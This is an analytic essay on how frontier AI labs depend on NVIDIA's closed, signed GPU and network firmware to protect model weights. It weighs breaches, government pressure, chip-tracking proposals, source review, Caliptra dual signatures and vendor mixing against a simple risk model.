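The defences inside a GPU accept anything its maker has signed, so they can't protect the weights if the maker signs something harmful. Most frontier labs use at least some NVIDIA GPUs. Many labs also buy NVIDIA's network equipment, so the same company may supply the firmware for the devices supposed to contain a compromised GPU.

### How much of a cluster runs NVIDIA's firmware

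NVIDIA bought the network-equipment maker Mellanox in 2020, and it now sells network cards, DPUs and switches as well as GPUs. Its GB200 NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs with 36 NVIDIA host processors and the NVIDIA switch chips that link the GPUs. A lab that buys the whole design, including the network, gets nearly all its important firmware from one company.

Large buyers often change parts of the design. In 2024 Meta described two clusters of about 24,000 NVIDIA GPUs each, one with NVIDIA's InfiniBand network and the other with Ethernet switches from Arista and Meta. AWS uses its own Nitro cards where another cloud might use BlueField DPUs. But a lab can't replace the firmware on the GPUs or on the NVLink switches between them.

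| Component | NVIDIA's product | Common alternatives | Open code | Closed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Google TPU, AWS Trainium, AMD Instinct | Kernel part of the driver | Firmware on the GPU's own processors; most of CUDA |
| Switch between GPUs | NVLink Switch | None for NVIDIA GPUs | Part of the driver | Chip firmware |
| NIC | ConnectX | Broadcom, cloud providers' own cards | Linux driver | Card firmware |
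| DPU | BlueField | AWS Nitro and other in-house cards | Most of the Linux system on the card | Network firmware |
| Cluster switch | Quantum, Spectrum | Arista, Cisco | SONiC, an open operating system that Spectrum can run | Chip firmware |
| BMC | Firmware based on OpenBMC | AMI, server makers | OpenBMC | Vendors' additions |

NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver in May 2022, and its Blackwell GPUs work only with this open version. Outsiders can therefore inspect the driver code that has the most power over the host. But the GSP on the GPU still runs closed firmware.

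The tools for checking a GPU also depend on NVIDIA. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service, runs an open-source program on each server that collects the GPU's signed firmware measurements. NVIDIA checks them with its own attestation service, daily or on demand. A customer can read the program's source code to confirm what it sends, but has to trust NVIDIA's verdict on the firmware.

### The case for accepting the dependence

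NVIDIA understands its GPUs far better than any customer does, and has written some of its most sensitive firmware in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that code is free of certain kinds of bugs. A lab that wrote its own GPU firmware would need hardware documentation it doesn't have, and would probably introduce more bugs than it removed.

NVIDIA also has a strong commercial reason to keep deliberate backdoors out of its firmware. If anyone found one, customers in every country would have reason to stop buying. When someone reports an ordinary bug, NVIDIA can fix it once for everyone, whereas customers with their own versions would each have to produce and test a fix.

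A lab that switched vendors would still have to trust a vendor's closed firmware. AMD publishes more of its GPU software than NVIDIA does, but its chips also run closed, signed firmware. A lab that moved from NVIDIA to AMD would also give up NVIDIA's more mature confidential computing.

Published source code doesn't guarantee security either. In 2024, someone planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after spending about two years gaining the trust of its developers. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public repository. No one caught the backdoor by reading the code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. He could trace the delay to its cause within days because he had the source code, which the owner of a strangely slow GPU with closed firmware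 would not have.

### The case against

Depending on one vendor creates a single point of failure. If a bug affects every GPU a lab owns and NVIDIA has no fix yet, the lab has to choose between running vulnerable machines and shutting them down. A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could sign malicious firmware that every device trusting the key would accept until the vendor revoked it.

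Customers also have no good way to check what the vendor tells them. Their own tests, like the acceptance tests in the draft SL5 standard, would probably miss a hidden backdoor. NVIDIA has an incentive to avoid backdoors, but an employee bribed or threatened by a foreign government does not share it.

States have good reason to target a company in this position. In November 2026, NVIDIA's board opened an independent investigation after reports that a Chinese intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*, the board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised, Huang supported the review, and China called the allegations "groundless speculation". Nothing in the reports concerns firmware, but customers who rely on NVIDIA's code also have to trust its people.

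A government could also try to compel the vendor by law. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign a version of the iPhone's operating system without the limits on guessing a passcode. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. A similar order could require NVIDIA to write and sign firmware with protections removed, perhaps in secret.

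A US government order to NVIDIA is a bigger threat to labs outside the US, because the government has easier ways to put pressure on an American lab than through its GPUs. Other governments could also put pressure on NVIDIA's staff, since the company has engineers in several countries, including many of its network specialists in Israel.

### What Lapsus$ took from NVIDIA in 2022

The best test of NVIDIA's own security is a breach in February 2022 by Lapsus$, a group that stole companies' data and threatened to publish it. The group claimed to have had access to NVIDIA's systems for about a week and to have taken a terabyte of data. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reports that NVIDIA confirmed the theft of employee passwords and some proprietary information, but did not confirm how much data was taken.

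HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* lists schematics, driver source code and firmware details among the material reportedly stolen. Lapsus$ also claimed, in a statement quoted by Digital Trends, to have "everything about falcon", the family of small processors that run much of the firmware inside NVIDIA's GPUs. Some of this rests only on the thieves' claims, which they had an interest in exaggerating, but they did publish part of the data, including source code.

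They also released two code-signing certificates, which identify NVIDIA as the author of Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them because of an exception for old software, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. The certificates would not have let anyone load altered GPU firmware, because a GPU checks its firmware against a different key.

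Lapsus$ probably didn't get a firmware-signing key. The group demanded that NVIDIA remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards, and claimed to have a tool that bypassed the limit. With the right key, it could have released signed firmware without the limit, and it had a clear motive to do so. No such firmware has appeared publicly in more than four years. This is reasonable evidence that the group didn't get the gaming cards' keys, and weaker evidence that it didn't get the keys for data-centre GPUs. Outsiders also couldn't tell if somebody else had quietly taken a key at the same time.

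The breach weakens the case for keeping firmware secret. If the claims about Falcon are true, the thieves had documentation that NVIDIA's customers still can't see. That documentation may have helped anyone who obtained it find exploitable bugs, possibly including some in the H100, which NVIDIA announced the following month.

Lapsus$, the group that stole NVIDIA's files, was not a state actor. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2023 that Lapsus$ and similar groups relied mostly on simple methods, such as stolen credentials and deceiving phone companies, and that some members were teenagers. A group at RAND's OC2 or OC3 could therefore get into NVIDIA's network and take valuable files. Getting the firmware-signing key or secretly inserting code into a release would have been much harder, though a state with more time and skill might begin the same way.

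### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful GPU it had designed to comply with US export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. They published no technical evidence. They had reason to be suspicious, because US lawmakers were openly proposing such functions, but China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

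MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied to the allegations in a blog post. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware and argues that governments should not require them. It says good security needs independent validation, but names no reviewer and gives no results a customer could check.

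The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to decrypt users' messages. NVIDIA argues that the chip's flaws show how built-in access helps attackers, but the best-known flaw let users escape surveillance and didn't let criminals read their messages. Each message carried a field that let the government recover the key, and the receiving chip checked that field with only a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random values until one passed, and then communicate without giving the government access. The flaw is a better example of a mandated control failing to provide the access it was built for.

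NVIDIA's general argument is still sound, since attackers can target any code that accepts remote commands. But in the H20 dispute, China had no public evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA couldn't show that there was none without giving outsiders access to the code. A lab that asked NVIDIA about backdoors would also get an answer it couldn't verify without that access.

### US proposals for location checks

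The US proposals aim to stop companies smuggling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill that would have regulators track chips after sale and would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is milder. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft does not appear to mandate kill switches, and it prohibits features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment.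 Periodic inspections would count, so the bill doesn't necessarily require any change to firmware. It also orders a study of stronger mechanisms, which the government could require later.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

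The industry called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

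In the most technical option, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds must have come from within 100 × *t* kilometres. A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

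In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a study of ways to track chips. The study found that only these timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Inventory software was not secure enough.

NVIDIA has nevertheless chosen a software tool. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A year earlier, NVIDIA had described the service as optional and unable to change a GPU's settings.

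Neither tool gives anyone access to model weights. A timed reply needs only a random number and a signature, and Fleet Intelligence is a program that runs on the host and has source code anyone can inspect. The start-up lock in Foster's first plan would have been a greater threat to a lab's ability to run its model than to the secrecy of the weights. So a lab has little reason to worry that location checks themselves could be used to steal weights.

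Code that answers outside messages could contain a bug, and a timed check needs a fast two-way connection that an isolated network would not otherwise have. A lab could send the messages through a separate channel that accepts only fixed-length data. The bill applies to chips sent abroad, so it would mainly affect a lab's foreign data centres.

Under political pressure, NVIDIA turned an optional service into a requirement in about a year, before any law obliged it to. For a customer that depends on one vendor, the speed of that change matters more than the service itself. NVIDIA made the change openly, but customers would be much less likely to notice a secret change to closed firmware.

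### Independent review and access to source code

A lab that can't inspect a vendor's firmware may be able to rely on an outside review. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, started a review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023 with support from Microsoft and Google. A device maker gives its source code and documentation to an approved security company, which looks for vulnerabilities. The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewers publish a short report with any remaining problems and the fingerprint of the firmware they examined. Without the programme, each large customer might have to pay for its own review of the same code.

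A lab that doesn't want to accept every NVIDIA release could use these fingerprints as its list of approved versions. This works only if the reviewers confirmed that the source they read produces the firmware with that fingerprint. Otherwise a dishonest vendor, or an intruder in its build system, could ship firmware that doesn't match the clean source the reviewers read.

Reviews are also slow. If one takes six weeks, a lab that waits for it before installing an update would miss RAND's 21-day deadline for SL2. The lab could install urgent fixes first and have them reviewed afterwards, but a thief inside the vendor could then disguise malicious code as an urgent fix.

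Participation in S.A.F.E. is voluntary, and each report covers one version of one device's firmware. A vendor can take part without submitting its most sensitive code, so a lab has to check which firmware the review covered.

A very large customer could instead ask for the source code under contract. RAND's SL4 calls for source audits of all hardware, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have an agreement to see the source of NVIDIA's GPU firmware. NVIDIA would be revealing valuable secrets to companies that increasingly design competing chips, so it would probably insist that the customer's engineers read the code on NVIDIA's premises.

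Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that reviewing a vendor's source code is useful but limited. From 2010, a centre funded by Huawei and overseen by the British government examined the source code of the company's telecoms equipment. It found serious vulnerabilities and poor engineering, which ordinary product tests might have missed. But for years it struggled to confirm that the source matched the software running on British networks, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably produce the same result from the same source. In 2019 the oversight board said it could give only limited assurance. A lab negotiating with NVIDIA should therefore ask for a repeatable build process as well as the source code.

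Source access helps most against exploited firmware, because reviewers can find ordinary bugs. It is less reliable against malicious vendor firmware, because a skilled insider can make a backdoor look like a mistake. AI models that are good at reading source code should make reviews cheaper and faster, but anyone who steals the code can use the same models to find bugs.

### Caliptra and a second signature

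In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. A chip maker builds Caliptra into a larger chip to give that chip an identity and record which firmware the chip loads. Anyone can inspect the circuit design and the code. The first full version came out in 2024, and AMD has announced plans to use it in its products. NVIDIA's involvement doesn't mean that its current GPUs contain Caliptra.

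Caliptra would make attestation easier to trust, because outsiders could check the part that takes the measurements. Like any attestation, this helps against altered firmware but does very little against exploited firmware. Customers would still have to trust that the manufactured chip matches the published design.

Caliptra can require updates to its own firmware to carry two signatures, one from the chip maker and one from the machine's owner. A more ambitious defence would be to apply this rule to all of a GPU's firmware, so that someone with NVIDIA's key could not install any of it without the lab's key as well. Petrie and Aarne propose a broader version for their own open device, in which several parties have to approve each update.

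Requiring the lab's signature as a second signature on firmware updates would stop a thief who has stolen only one key, and would prevent a government from changing the lab's firmware without the lab's approval. It wouldn't help if the lab signed a malicious update because it couldn't see what the update contained. The requirement works best with source review, which gives the lab a basis for signing or refusing.

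Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the trusted functions in a separate, open processor because auditors would find it hard to verify firmware on a proprietary chip. They guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra 1–2% on hardware costs, or 5% if regulation required it. For a $10 billion cluster, that is $100–200 million ordinarily, or $500 million under regulation.

### Mixing vendors and building chips in-house

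Buying accelerators from several vendors can make theft easier if the lab runs complete copies of its model on each vendor's chips, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of compromising any one vendor's firmware, and the chances are independent. The thief's chance of compromising at least one rises from 10% with one vendor to 19% with two and 27% with three.

Mixing vendors helps when the thief has to defeat all of them. If the GPU and the device that limits outgoing data come from different vendors, and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 1%. A lab that buys GPUs, DPUs and switches from NVIDIA loses most of this advantage against malicious vendor firmware, because an intruder or a government order at NVIDIA could affect them all. Buying the limiting device elsewhere is much cheaper than replacing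 the GPUs.

A second type of accelerator is still useful. If researchers find a serious flaw in one vendor's firmware, the lab can move its most sensitive models to the other type while it waits for a fix. The lab also has more bargaining power when it asks for access to source code. Anthropic already uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, though mainly to get enough computing power at a good price. But a lab with two types of accelerator needs a second set of software, and its engineers have to understand a second security design.

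A company that designs its own accelerator can inspect and change the firmware it writes, as Google has done with the TPU for about a decade. Google still relies on Broadcom for parts of the design and on TSMC for manufacture, but it doesn't need another company to sign its own code. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Google's parent company tracks the location of its TPUs to protect them from theft. A similar function caused much argument in NVIDIA's case, but here the owner of the chips controls the tracking.

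Designing chips in-house moves the insider risk from an outside vendor to the company itself, but doesn't remove it. A malicious engineer at Google could attack TPU firmware, just as one at NVIDIA could attack GPU firmware, and Linwei Ding's theft of TPU documents shows that Google's staff can take its chip secrets. TPU bugs may also go unnoticed for longer, because far fewer outsiders have examined TPUs than NVIDIA GPUs. A lab that rents TPUs still depends on a vendor's closed firmware, in this case Google's.

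Few companies can follow Google's example. Designing an accelerator takes years and makes financial sense only for a company that needs a very large number of them. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was developing one with Broadcom. This should give OpenAI more control over the firmware than it has with NVIDIA, though that depends on how much of the code Broadcom writes.

| Option | Exploited firmware | Altered firmware | Malicious vendor firmware | Main cost |
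|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.A.F.E. review | Finds some bugs | May find flaws in signature checks | Can expose a release built for one customer | Fees and delayed updates |
| Source access under contract | Finds more bugs if the lab has the experts | The same | Helps if the build is repeatable; a hidden backdoor may escape | Scarce engineers and a difficult negotiation |
| Caliptra | Little effect | Makes attestation more trustworthy | Helps only if all firmware needs the owner's signature | Changes to future chips |
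| Several accelerator vendors | Adds targets, but gives the lab an alternative | The same | The same | Duplicate software and security work |
| Output limit from a different vendor | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | A restriction on legitimate traffic |
| In-house accelerator | Lets the owner find and fix bugs | The owner controls the signing key | Moves the risk to the owner's staff and suppliers | Years of work and a very large investment |

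### Which attackers a lab can accept this risk from

A lab can accept closed firmware if the remaining risk is low enough even without inspecting it. A rough test multiplies two probabilities:

R = *q* × *e*

Here *q* is the chance that an attacker compromises the vendor's firmware on the lab's machines, and *e* is the chance that the weights then leave the lab despite every defence that doesn't depend on that vendor. The table uses invented values and assumes that the lab will tolerate a 1% risk from each level of attacker. It compares ordinary network monitoring, which lets the weights out half the time, with a strict output limit that fails 2% of the time.

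| Attacker | *q* | Risk with ordinary monitoring | Risk with an independent output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| OC4 | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| OC5 | 40% | 20% | 0.8% |

With these values, a lab that wants to stop criminals can accept NVIDIA's firmware as it is if the lab installs updates quickly. OC1 and OC2 attackers are even less of a concern. Against OC4 attackers, the lab needs either a limit on outgoing data that is enforced without relying on NVIDIA's firmware, or a much lower *q*. Review and source access could reduce *q* for OC4, because the main danger at that level is an exploitable bug.

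The result for OC5 is much less robust. If the output limit fails 10% of the time instead of 2%, the risk rises to 4%. If the limit runs on NVIDIA's DPU or switch, malicious vendor firmware could disable it, and the risk returns to about 20%. A lab that serves the public may not be able to use a strict limit.

Supporters of accepting the dependence would say that 40% is far too high, because no one has publicly shown a case of malicious GPU firmware and NVIDIA has strong reasons to prevent one. Opponents would answer that such an attack might never become public. More research on known cases won't settle this, since both sides expect very few public cases.

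They would also disagree about source review. One side sees it as an expensive way to find bugs that NVIDIA's own engineers would probably find anyway, and the other sees it as the only way to replace a vendor's promise with evidence. NVIDIA could answer part of the question by planting several backdoors of varying difficulty in a private copy of its firmware and seeing how many an outside team found.

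The disagreement is sharpest for labs outside the United States. An American lab that trusts its own government may consider a secret order to NVIDIA unlikely. A French lab with the same GPUs and defences could reasonably put *q* higher, and it can't switch to a French accelerator because none offers comparable performance.
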